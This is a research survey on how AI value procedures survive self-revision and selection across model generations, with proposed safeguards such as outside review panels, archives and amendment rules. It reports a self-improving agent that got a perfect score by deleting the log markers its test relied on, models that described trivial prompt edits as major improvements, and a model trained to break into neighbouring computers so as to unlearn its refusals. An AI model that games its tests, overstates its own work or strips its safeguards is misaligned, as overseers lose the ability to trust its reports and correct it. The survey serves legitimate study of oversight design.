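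GPT-5.1 is the most troubling case. By the standard of the prompt under which they were approved, its new prompts were worse more than twice as often as they were better. The new prompts had grown long and heavily structured, and the judge often gave higher ratings to the shorter, more focused answers that the old prompts produced. None of the six models identified this kind of problem in its own work. None of their 631 notes and explanations mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance, and no model repeated a test to check.

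The models' explanations made their changes sound more significant than they were. When GPT-4o wrote version 50, it kept the eight-section outline of version 49 and swapped adjectives, such as "Dynamic" for "Adaptive", but described the result as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the new prompt a real step forward. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have approved both changes. A value procedure can displace its rivals because it comes with a fluent justification, and in these cases the fluent justifications accompanied changes with little or no visible effect.

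The audit has weaknesses. GPT-4o reversed its verdict 20 times out of 20, so it was choosing by position; a judge that picked at random would have agreed with itself about half the time. Such a judge could easily miss a small improvement. The good result for Claude Opus comes mostly from its first prompt, which replaced an empty one. The two Claude models made only six later changes in total, and the verdicts on those split evenly. Across the five audited models, a first prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

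Models that rejected more of their drafts tended to stop earlier, but there were exceptions. Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44% of its drafts and rarely stopped, while Grok-4 rejected 18% and usually did. In one run, Gemini adopted a series of identities and, under each new one, criticized the last. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener because a tapestry doesn't grow, and later replaced the Gardener because gardening implied too much responsibility. In another run, Sonnet cut a 269-word prompt to eight words ("Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.") and then stopped.

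The instructions also affected how often runs stopped. With no assigned goal, 15 of 18 runs stopped, compared with 9 when the model was told to make itself happier and 7 when it was told to improve itself. A developer who asks each model to improve its value document may therefore get changes that the model makes only because it was asked to.

The values that all six models shared (honesty, clarity and curiosity) were already in the first version of their prompts. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception or the pursuit of power. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values outside the experiment, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The trained model was probably supplying the same values every time, like the people who redrew Sperber's star, so the prompts may not be why the values survived revision. A successor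 with different training would not have the same source for these values.

The wording was also less stable than the themes. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four basic groups of values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty) disappeared from the prompt at some point. A model can also keep the word "honesty" in its instructions and still flatter its users, and Stroganov did not test for this.

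### Bold and cautious coding agents

The mathematics of locked procedures and the models of human openness both suggest that caution has an advantage when values compete to survive. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) instead compared agents by their work and found no advantage for caution. In the experiment, Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. Each session started from the code and notes saved in the previous one, so the agent built on its earlier work without remembering the conversation.

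At the start of every session, most versions of the agent read a short statement of values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what people care about. The agent was instructed to prefer a bold transformation to a safe adjustment in the *openness* version, and to reuse proven approaches in the *conservation* version. Other versions had a statement about personal success, a statement about the good of others, no values statement, or irrelevant text of a similar length. Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times on each of six tasks, for a total of 360 runs.

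Across all six tasks, a randomly chosen openness run outscored a randomly chosen conservation run about 79% of the time. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon around the right points, every openness run beat every conservation run. In the sliding-tile game 2048, there was no real difference between them. Overall, openness runs also did better than runs with no values, and conservation runs did worse.

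This is evidence against the idea that cautious values always prevail, but only where someone measures performance and acts on it. The agents did not compete for successors, and the set-up restored the original statement before every session, so a poor statement stayed in use regardless of its results. If a developer had kept only the best-scoring agents, openness would have spread.

A developer who selected agents by score would probably have spread harder-to-maintain code along with openness. The openness agents wrote longer and more complex programs, and on the two tasks where language models reviewed the final code, the models rated these agents' code harder to maintain on average. Maintainability did not count toward the scores, so selection could have spread this trait without rewarding it, just as Soubki's training could spread deference.

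Liang and colleagues also repeated the polygon problem with agents that could revise their values after each session and pass the revised version on. These are the average final scores:

| Starting values | Values fixed | Values open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Good of others | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
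| Personal success | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Revision shrank the gap between the best and worst average scores from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. The openness agents got significantly worse, the conservation agents got significantly better, and the other changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The average for the four real sets of values hardly moved, from about 547,000 to 546,000, though it should have risen if revision had worked as a search for better values. Revision looks more like a drift towards whatever the model tends to write.

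The statements also grew to several times their original length, and most turned into advice about the polygon problem. Under pressure to score well, agents had apparently begun using their value statements to keep notes on the task. The conservation statement favoured proven approaches, but the agents that inherited it still revised it enough to change their results.

Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values. That follows from the table for a developer who starts from a good statement, since revision made the openness agents worse. But a developer who had unknowingly started from the conservation statement would have gained about 25,000 points by letting the agents revise it. The case for allowing revision depends on developers not knowing whether their starting statement is good.

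Two smaller tests are relevant to inheritance and variation. When Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules with the same priorities, the agents' scores fell. The new version was also longer, so the style may not be the cause, but the result shows that a successor that restates a value could act differently. In the game 2048, the choice of values made much less difference when the agents could only adjust the settings of a ready-made program than when they could write the whole program, so a system's values may matter more when it can change more.

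Experiments with weaker models may give misleading results. Openness still helped on the polygon problem with Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, but not with Claude Haiku, whose programs barely improved regardless of its values.

### Improvement methods that can edit themselves

Agents in these experiments could change their values or their code, but not the routine of reading, revising and saving. In the Hyperagents system, agents can change that routine too. Its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, had a fixed step that used past results to decide what the program should improve next. This worked for coding, because a program that got better at coding also got better at editing itself, whereas getting better at writing poetry would not have had that effect. Zhang and colleagues made the step editable, and the programs then improved at tasks such as paper review, on which the earlier system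 had done poorly unless somebody adapted it by hand.

Progress nearly stopped when Zhang and colleagues removed either the archive of earlier programs that new ones built on or the ability to improve the method. That fits the first premise, since the archive supplies the variation. The best support for the second premise is that the improved methods carried over to new tasks and kept improving there.

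The programs can also plan ahead. Each has access to its predecessors, their results and the number of rounds remaining, and can make changes that may improve results only generations later. The self-copying programs in Avida could not plan ahead, and selection trapped them at low mutation rates. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether planning ahead lets a lineage survive a long period of worse results. In a preliminary experiment, they also let the programs change the rule for choosing parents, but the tests stayed fixed.

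A program can sometimes defeat a fixed test without changing it. The descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score did so by deleting the log markers that the test relied on. A rule that favours high scores would have given it more successors than one that kept the markers and still made a few errors. This is a clear example of the fourth premise, on a task where the right answer was known. A company that kept control of its value tests would face the same problem if the model wrote the records that the reviewers read.

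### Survival as the only test

One response to unreliable tests is to do without them. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) put a small language model into a network of simulated computers and told it to find and free storage space for future backups. The model wrote code, a computer ran it, and only attempts that gained space went into the training data for the next version. Dodgson and colleagues argue that the model has no score to exploit, because the space it gains is what would let copies of it survive.

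They followed three lineages, which they named Terese, Miri and Katalin, through 13 versions. For the first five versions, all three trained on everything their own lineage had produced. After that, Terese continued in the same way, Miri used only the three most recent sets of data, and Katalin used the three that had performed best. In separate tests, each version gained the following amount of space per run, in thousands of megabytes:

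| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 11 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese (all data) | 5.2 | 19.9 | 21.4 | 25.6 |
| Miri (most recent data) | 5.7 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| Katalin (best data) | 7.3 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 9.5 |

Selection by survival produced real improvement in all three lineages, and the improvement lasted in two of them. Dodgson and colleagues attribute Katalin's collapse to the record performances it was given, which came from different periods and did not fit together. That would match the simulated laboratories, where picking only the top performers rewarded methods with erratic results. But each rule was tested on only one lineage. By version 5, Terese was already gaining nearly twice as much space as Miri, although the two had started from identical models and followed the same rule. Chance alone can evidently produce large differences between lineages,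 so the experiment can't establish that the rule caused the collapse.

In Terese and Katalin, the share of code that worked at the first attempt fell to zero, while much more of the code eventually worked. Dodgson and colleagues think the models had learned to fail on purpose, because each error message gave them information and another chance to experiment. The design also allows a simpler explanation, because when an attempt gained space, every step that led to it went into the training data, including the failed first version. The next generation could therefore learn to fail first and then repair the code, without planning to.

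The experiment supports the first three premises more fully than the others do, since code varied, later versions inherited what worked, and only survivors counted. It also shows what is lost when judgement is removed, because the system could not tell from freed space whether taking it was a good idea. The team even made the model break into neighbouring computers, partly to see how long it would take to "unlearn" its training to refuse destructive requests. When a value procedure is tested purely on survival, the test can't be gamed, but only because it no longer measures value.

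### Seeking reward and being selected by it

None of these results requires an AI system to think about how training will affect it. But a system might also work out what earns a reward and aim for that directly, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training would favour reward-seeking over habits that earn rewards without any thought of them. It suggests that varied training favours reward-seeking, because a habit that suits one kind of task may be useless on the next, while working out what the grader wants can help on all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

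Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of its training and taught each one that its grader would reward one thing while its users or another authority wanted something else. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and did not find it. This one failed replication on a different model suggests that the effect depends on the model or on how its developers trained it, but doesn't refute the original result.

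A reward-seeking model could also consider how its answers will shape its successors. It might then give the answers that training rewards in order to keep its present values from changing. That would be a deliberate attempt at self-perpetuation, and the model would need to understand the training process to make it. Selection can preserve values without any such understanding. The two are hard to tell apart from results alone, because the values persist in both cases. Researchers could try to separate them by running the same training twice and telling the model about it in only one run. If a value persists equally well in both runs, the model's planning is probably not the cause, unless the model guessed how it was being trained without being told.

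## What weakens selection for persistence

To help value procedures last because they track value, a developer can change what leads to a procedure being passed on, who decides which procedures continue, or how many different procedures there are to choose from. Simulations and experiments give some support to each remedy, but each has a drawback. Each safeguard is also a rule that later generations may weaken, and if they cannot change it, they inherit its mistakes.

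### Better tests for harmful beliefs

Jonathan Eicher's *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* examines changes in what developers reward. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a signal, which is how good it looks on a test of values, and a true value, which is how much good it does in the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm, even if no model intends to deceive. Models with higher average signals leave more successors, so true value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal.

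In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between them, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when there is no correlation, and still about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Selection can increase this share. A test that eliminated every belief with a negative signal would remove half of all beliefs but none of the deceptive ones, so their share would double. In the runs with no correlation, it ended at about 35%. The final test scores were almost the same whatever the correlation, so they didn't show whether the surviving beliefs did any good.

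A later version drew beliefs from three groups. Benign beliefs looked good and did good, neutral beliefs did little of either, and deceptive beliefs looked as good as benign ones but did harm. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive group, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population. The test could filter out neutral beliefs but could not separate deceptive beliefs from benign ones. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 32% also counts beliefs from the other groups that happened to look good and do harm, and some of those were in the starting population.

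Eicher then compared several remedies with a baseline in which the tests and the evaluators never changed. Updating the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value fell by 0.06. Another remedy gradually raised the correlation between signal and true value, to represent evaluators getting better at recognising harm. This cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell by 0.10 and the gain in true value was too small to be sure of. Combining both changes with random mutation of beliefs worked best. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 percentage points, true value rose by 0.12, and test scores stayed about the same.

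Mutation is a surprising part of a remedy because, under fixed tests and strong selection, it raised average test scores from 0.70 to 0.96 while true value remained slightly below zero. Eicher argues that mutation supplies new beliefs to select from, so it helps only if the tests reward the right ones. Eicher did not test the three remedies in pairs, so one of them may contribute little to the combined result.

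Eicher's simulation also makes evaluators improve by raising the correlation on schedule. A company would have to find out how to recognise a better value procedure, which is the hardest part. Harris's advice to reward objective performance avoids that problem, but it means selecting procedures through their side effects.

### Paying for rigour

Science funders must also choose what to reward. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens add research grants to the simulation in which careless methods spread among laboratories. Each study now costs one unit of money, and ten labs at a time compete for a grant. Care no longer slows a lab down, but careless labs still publish more because journals always accept positive results and usually reject negative ones. The labs that publish most are still the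 ones that start new labs.

When grants went to the lab with the most publications, false findings multiplied. Awarding grants by lottery slowed the decline in methods but did not change where it ended, because a lottery does not counter the pressure from hiring. Giving every grant to the lab with the lowest false positive rate worked well as long as grants were small and labs needed many of them. When grants were very large, a lucky early award could keep a lab publishing for a long time, and methods could eventually degrade even under this rule.

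Funders rarely know a lab's error rate precisely, so Smaldino and colleagues also tested less demanding policies. Giving about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous labs and the rest by lottery brought much of the benefit. A *modified lottery*, which picks at random among labs that meet a minimum standard, did too. Even a lenient standard that excluded only labs with a false positive rate of 30% or more often cut the share of false findings in the literature by 60%, compared with a pure lottery. Both policies worked best with small grants. With larger grants, they depended more on better peer review and the publication of negative results.

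A developer choosing among candidate models could also use a modified lottery. With the figures from the earlier example of laboratories, where half are careless and 60% of those are caught, picking the top scorer out of ten selects a careless candidate 89% of the time. If the developer picks at random among all the candidates that pass, the chance is 20 in 70, or 29%. But the developer will then often pass over the most capable candidate, which a company in close competition may not accept.

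The same simulations show why journals would have to publish nearly all negative results for this measure to work by itself. One hypothesis in ten is true, and labs detect 80% of true effects. A lab with a false positive rate of 5% therefore gets positive results from 12.5% of its studies, and a lab that confirms every false hypothesis gets them from 98%. If journals publish half of all negative results, the two labs publish 56% and 99% of their studies. If journals publish nine in ten, the labs publish 91% and nearly 100%, and selection for the most published lab can still act on that difference.

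Peer review improved the labs' methods only when it was nearly perfect. When it was very good but short of that, the published literature improved while the methods remained poor, because reviewers removed false findings after careless labs had produced them, and those labs still published the most. A developer who screens a model's answers for bad moral advice may get the same result. Users see better answers, but the procedure that produces them is under the same selection as before, and its faults will reappear if anyone removes the screen.

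Rewarding rigour has drawbacks. Assessing it takes a lot of expert time, and labs can learn to game automated assessments. Smaldino and colleagues also point out that the most rigorous research may be very uninteresting. Similarly, a value procedure could make few mistakes because it declines to judge difficult cases.

### Separating the proposer from the judge

In the company's case, the same model proposed replacing the month's trial, judged its own comparison good enough, and wrote the package its successor learned from. With an evaluator from outside the lineage, what survives no longer depends on what a model using the procedure would approve. In the experiment that trained models to gamble, replacing the judge reversed the trend in one run. Eicher similarly recommends review by people with no stake in a model's survival, such as a government standards body, when models pass on their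 beliefs unaltered.

An outside judge is not enough if the model controls the rest of the process. A model that writes the records the judge reads can leave out evidence, as the coding agent did when it deleted the log markers. A model that prepares its successor's training data can pass on a draft the judge rejected, possibly without meaning to, because its own habits shape the examples it writes. A safer process has the model draft changes, a panel with its own access to the evidence decide on them, and engineers build the training package from the approved text.

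The gambling experiment also suggests how much an outside judge might help, since a trait there changed in proportion to the judge's agreement with it. Suppose a procedure's own reviews correlate at 0.5 with how hard a draft would be to amend, and an outside panel's decisions correlate at 0.1. Given the same drafts, resistance to amendment would spread about a fifth as fast under the panel.

However, selection would now favour procedures that please the panel. The panel may also be less independent than it looks. A judge model from another company may have learned from much the same texts, and human judges may have spent years taking advice from earlier models in the lineage. Outside judgement also takes time, so the company will be tempted to let the model decide when a deadline is close.

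### A test with a better rival

Lewis argued that even a good method has to recommend itself, so outside judges need better evidence than a procedure's rating of itself. They could check whether a procedure ever rates a rival above itself when the rival does better on cases that both accept.

The two weather forecasters show why this question is more informative. Before any results come in, each expects to do better than the other, but both accept the record of whether it rained. If it rains on 30 of the next 100 days and they repeat the same forecasts, the one who says 70% gets an average penalty of 0.37 and the one who says 20% gets 0.22. The first forecaster can then admit that the other did better without giving up any standard.

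For value procedures, the developer could start with 200 past cases in which the current procedure and a rival gave the same verdict after a long review with all the facts. The developer then applies each procedure to the cases again, with less time and only the facts known at first. Suppose the current procedure matches the agreed verdict in 150 cases and the rival in 180. The developer shows both sets of results to a model that uses the current procedure and asks which procedure its successor should use. Half the time, the developer hides which results belong to which procedure. If the model picks the rival only when the names are hidden, it is favouring its own procedure.

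The test also needs worse rivals, because otherwise a procedure that accepted every rival would pass. A good procedure might accept a better rival in 80% of trials and a worse one in 10%. A locked procedure would never accept either, and an overly permissive one would accept both nearly every time. In Stroganov's blind audit, which came close to part of this test, GPT-5.1 often marked down replacements it had approved.

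A procedure can pass the test without deserving to. It could reject any case on which it did badly, so the developer has to settle the list of cases beforehand. The two procedures may also share a mistake. For example, two procedures from a slaveholding society could both accept slavery and treat each other's verdicts as correct.

Selection itself creates a third problem. If conceding has no consequences, a system may concede only when someone is testing it. If conceding has consequences, rivals replace the procedures that concede, and over time only procedures that never concede remain, just as openness disappeared from Ghirlanda's simulated populations. The developer can counter this by requiring a winning rival to pass the same test before it takes over. No one has tried the full test on value procedures.

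### Exact copies and archives

Another remedy is to give every successor an exact copy of its predecessor's procedure. No new variants then arise, and selection ends when only one procedure remains. But the copies preserve every error in the original. In Eicher's runs without mutation, the outcome depended largely on chance and on the beliefs the models started with. Stronger selection brought the population to its final state sooner but hardly changed that state.

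Copying a value procedure exactly and permanently makes sense only if the first procedure is better than any that later generations would find, and developers can't know that. Exact copying is more useful for a limited time. A developer who suspects a fault can freeze the procedure while investigating, so that the fault doesn't spread or change.

An archive of earlier and rival procedures lets a lineage keep revising and still be able to go back. In Lo and Zhao's model, a population recovers from a wrong target only if a lineage with the right behaviour survives somewhere. A stored copy can do so without competing. The stalled gambling run that restarted with the original model's answers is a little direct evidence that old versions can restore variation.

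To see how much an archive could help, suppose that each generation has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that the lineage's own reviews never detect. Without an archive, 92% of lineages would have such a fault after 50 generations. Suppose instead that every five generations, outsiders compare the current procedure with archived ones and restore a sound version in half of the faulty lineages. The share with a fault then eventually alternates between 18% just after a comparison and 37% just before the next.

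Restoring an earlier version can discard good changes along with the bad one. Restoring a single clause loses less, but a clause written for an old procedure may not fit a new one. The archive also needs competing procedures from outside the lineage, since all the lineage's own versions may share an original fault. The current model should not be able to edit the archive or decide when people consult it.

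### When safeguards are open to revision

If the lineage can revise the threshold for the lottery, the panel's right to judge, the test with a rival and the schedule for consulting the archive, these safeguards are subject to the same selection as the rest of the procedure. The month's trial was also a safeguard, and the model replaced it for a respectable reason. If each generation has a 3% chance of dropping a safeguard and nobody ever restores it, only about 22% of lineages still have it after 50 generations, even if no model ever opposed it.

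A safeguard that nobody can revise is a locked procedure, so the argument for letting value procedures correct themselves is also an argument against it. A review panel may turn out to be biased, or a threshold may exclude the best procedures. Locking in a rule to keep copies of old versions is unlikely to lock in a moral error, because the rule assumes almost nothing about what is valuable. Locking a panel's membership or standards is much riskier, because the panel has to judge procedures on their merits.

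A safeguard's effect may also change even if its text is locked. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) observes that American judges have filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century document to suit modern life, although its text does not explicitly give them that power. A clause that requires "independent review" could stay the same for fifty generations while models gradually come to accept a slightly altered copy of themselves as independent.

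### A voting rule that outlasts a better one

If a safeguard governs its own revision, its survival is little reason to trust it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) shows this for groups that vote on ordinary proposals and can also vote to change the voting rule, which specifies how many votes a change needs. A rule is *self-stable* if, under that rule, no other rule would get enough votes to replace it.

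One of their examples has ten voters. Four are cautious, and each has a 1% chance of supporting any given proposal. The other six are keen on change, and each has a 99% chance of supporting it. They choose the voting rule before they know what the proposals will be. The cautious voters' favorite rule requires eight votes to pass a proposal, and the keen voters' favorite requires four. The keen voters don't want a lower threshold because, when exactly three people support a proposal, each keen voter is slightly more likely to oppose it than to support it.

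| Votes needed for a change | Who wants a different rule most | Can they get it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (simple majority) | The six keen voters, who want 4 | Yes, they have exactly six votes |
| 4 | The four cautious voters, who want 8 | Yes, they have exactly four votes |
| 8 | The six keen voters, who want 4 | No, they are two votes short |

A group that starts with majority rule can therefore lower the requirement to four votes, then raise it to eight, and stay there. A requirement of seven votes would also last. Barberà and Jackson do not model how groups move from one rule to another, but both changes would pass under their assumptions.

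The rule that lasts is worse for the group as a whole. Barberà and Jackson build on a result that majority rule maximizes voters' total expected satisfaction. In this group of ten, about six voters get their way in an average decision under majority rule, but only about four do when a change needs eight votes, because hardly anything passes.

Some groups never settle on a voting rule. In another of the paper's examples, five voters have no self-stable rule, because under every possible rule enough of them prefer a different one to replace it. A separate, harder rule for amendments can prevent this, but it protects whatever voting rule is in place when the group adopts it. If the group of ten needed seven votes to change its voting rule, neither faction could abolish majority rule, but neither could abolish the eight-vote rule if the group had started with that.

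Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business is self-stable for any group of voters if amendments require unanimity. They state that they do not aim to show which constitutions are better.

An amendment rule also has to cover every way of making a change. California used to require a two-thirds vote to pass school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% with only 53.4% of the vote. A company would leave a similar gap if changes to its value procedure needed outside consent but its model could redefine "outside".

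### How long constitutions last

National constitutions that were easier to amend have tended to last longer than those that resisted revision. Elkins and colleagues compiled a history of 792 constitutional systems since 1789 and estimate that half of all constitutions are gone by age 18. A constitution that was easy to amend had an estimated 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend.

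Their explanation is that leaders who can amend a constitution that gets in their way may have no need to replace it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he replaced it in 1937 with one that gave him more power. Decades later, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got around similar limits by amendment, and their constitutions survived.

These later constitutions lasted because their safeguards gave way, which is not entirely reassuring. Flexibility can preserve a document without preserving the part that constrains the powerful. A value procedure that allows easy amendment might likewise last because its checks are removed one after another. Mexico's constitution of 1917 did better, since it has been amended but its strict limit of one presidential term has held. Elkins and colleagues credit the great respect the document enjoyed.

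The figures of 70% and 13% are also less reliable than they appear. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment rules to estimate how easy it was to amend, based on a statistical model of how often countries with different rules made amendments. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) found that a country's amendment culture, measured by rates of amendment, predicts constitutional change better than its formal rule does. If the rules have little effect on how often countries amend, an estimate based on them is a poor measure of flexibility.

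Individual cases differ on whether flexibility helps a constitution last. Ginsburg and Melton, in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, credit flexibility for the document's survival since 1814 and call it a better model of endurance than the American one. Norway's foreign ministry funded the project, so they were not wholly independent. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years. Only the American constitution has lasted longer than Norway's, and it is hard to amend and has adapted largely through the courts.

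This evidence qualifies the idea that locked procedures have an advantage in AI. Rigid constitutions fail when someone is strong enough to replace them. As long as developers control training, a value procedure that blocks every amendment gives them a reason to discard it and start again. Blocking amendments helps the procedure persist only if developers cannot or will not replace it, for example because many other systems depend on it.

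A constitution can also last without being good. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, outlasted his rule, though with significant amendments. Elkins and colleagues suspect that stable constitutions are good for democracy but leave the question open. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), they name flexibility, specific detail and inclusion as features that help a constitution last.

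### Slower changes and outside consent

There are several compromises between a safeguard that anyone can revise and one that nobody can, such as making revision slower at higher levels. In Norway, The Local reports, a constitutional amendment has to be proposed soon after one general election, and parliament can vote on it only after the next. A company could let its model change individual value judgements at any time, but require a later generation and a new panel to approve any change to the amendment clause.

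Suppose a harmful change has a 30% chance of passing one review and a good change has an 80% chance. If a change has to pass two independent reviews, those chances fall to 9% and 64%. The second review stops most of the harmful changes that the first would let through, along with a fifth of the good ones. It helps much less if the second reviewer is a model that learned from the first. An archived model trained before anyone proposed the change would be more independent, but it would know less about recent problems.

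Another compromise is to make a safeguard harder to remove than to restore. Suppose a lineage drops the safeguard in 5% of the generations that have it and restores it in 5% of those that lack it. The safeguard will be in place half the time. Now suppose removal requires outside consent, which cuts its rate to 1%, and any reviewer can ask for the old version back, which raises the restoration rate to 20%. The safeguard will then be in place about 95% of the time. This arrangement leaves the safeguard open to correction, but it would keep a misguided safeguard in place just as effectively. Someone outside the lineage also has to decide what counts as removal.

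Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, so that the dead would not govern the living. If a value procedure expired after a set number of generations unless people outside the lineage renewed it, being hard to amend would no longer help it survive. But safeguards would expire too, perhaps when they were most inconvenient. Elkins and colleagues warn that frequent changes to fundamental rules let opportunistic leaders design institutions for their own short-term benefit, and a model or a developer could exploit each expiry in the same way.

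All these compromises include outside consent, which has to be real. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions ratified by the public, or by a convention it had elected, lasted longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum does not confer legitimacy. Approval from a panel that accepts whatever the model drafts does not confer legitimacy on a value procedure either. The company could check its panel by occasionally submitting an amendment with a known flaw and seeing whether the panel rejects it.
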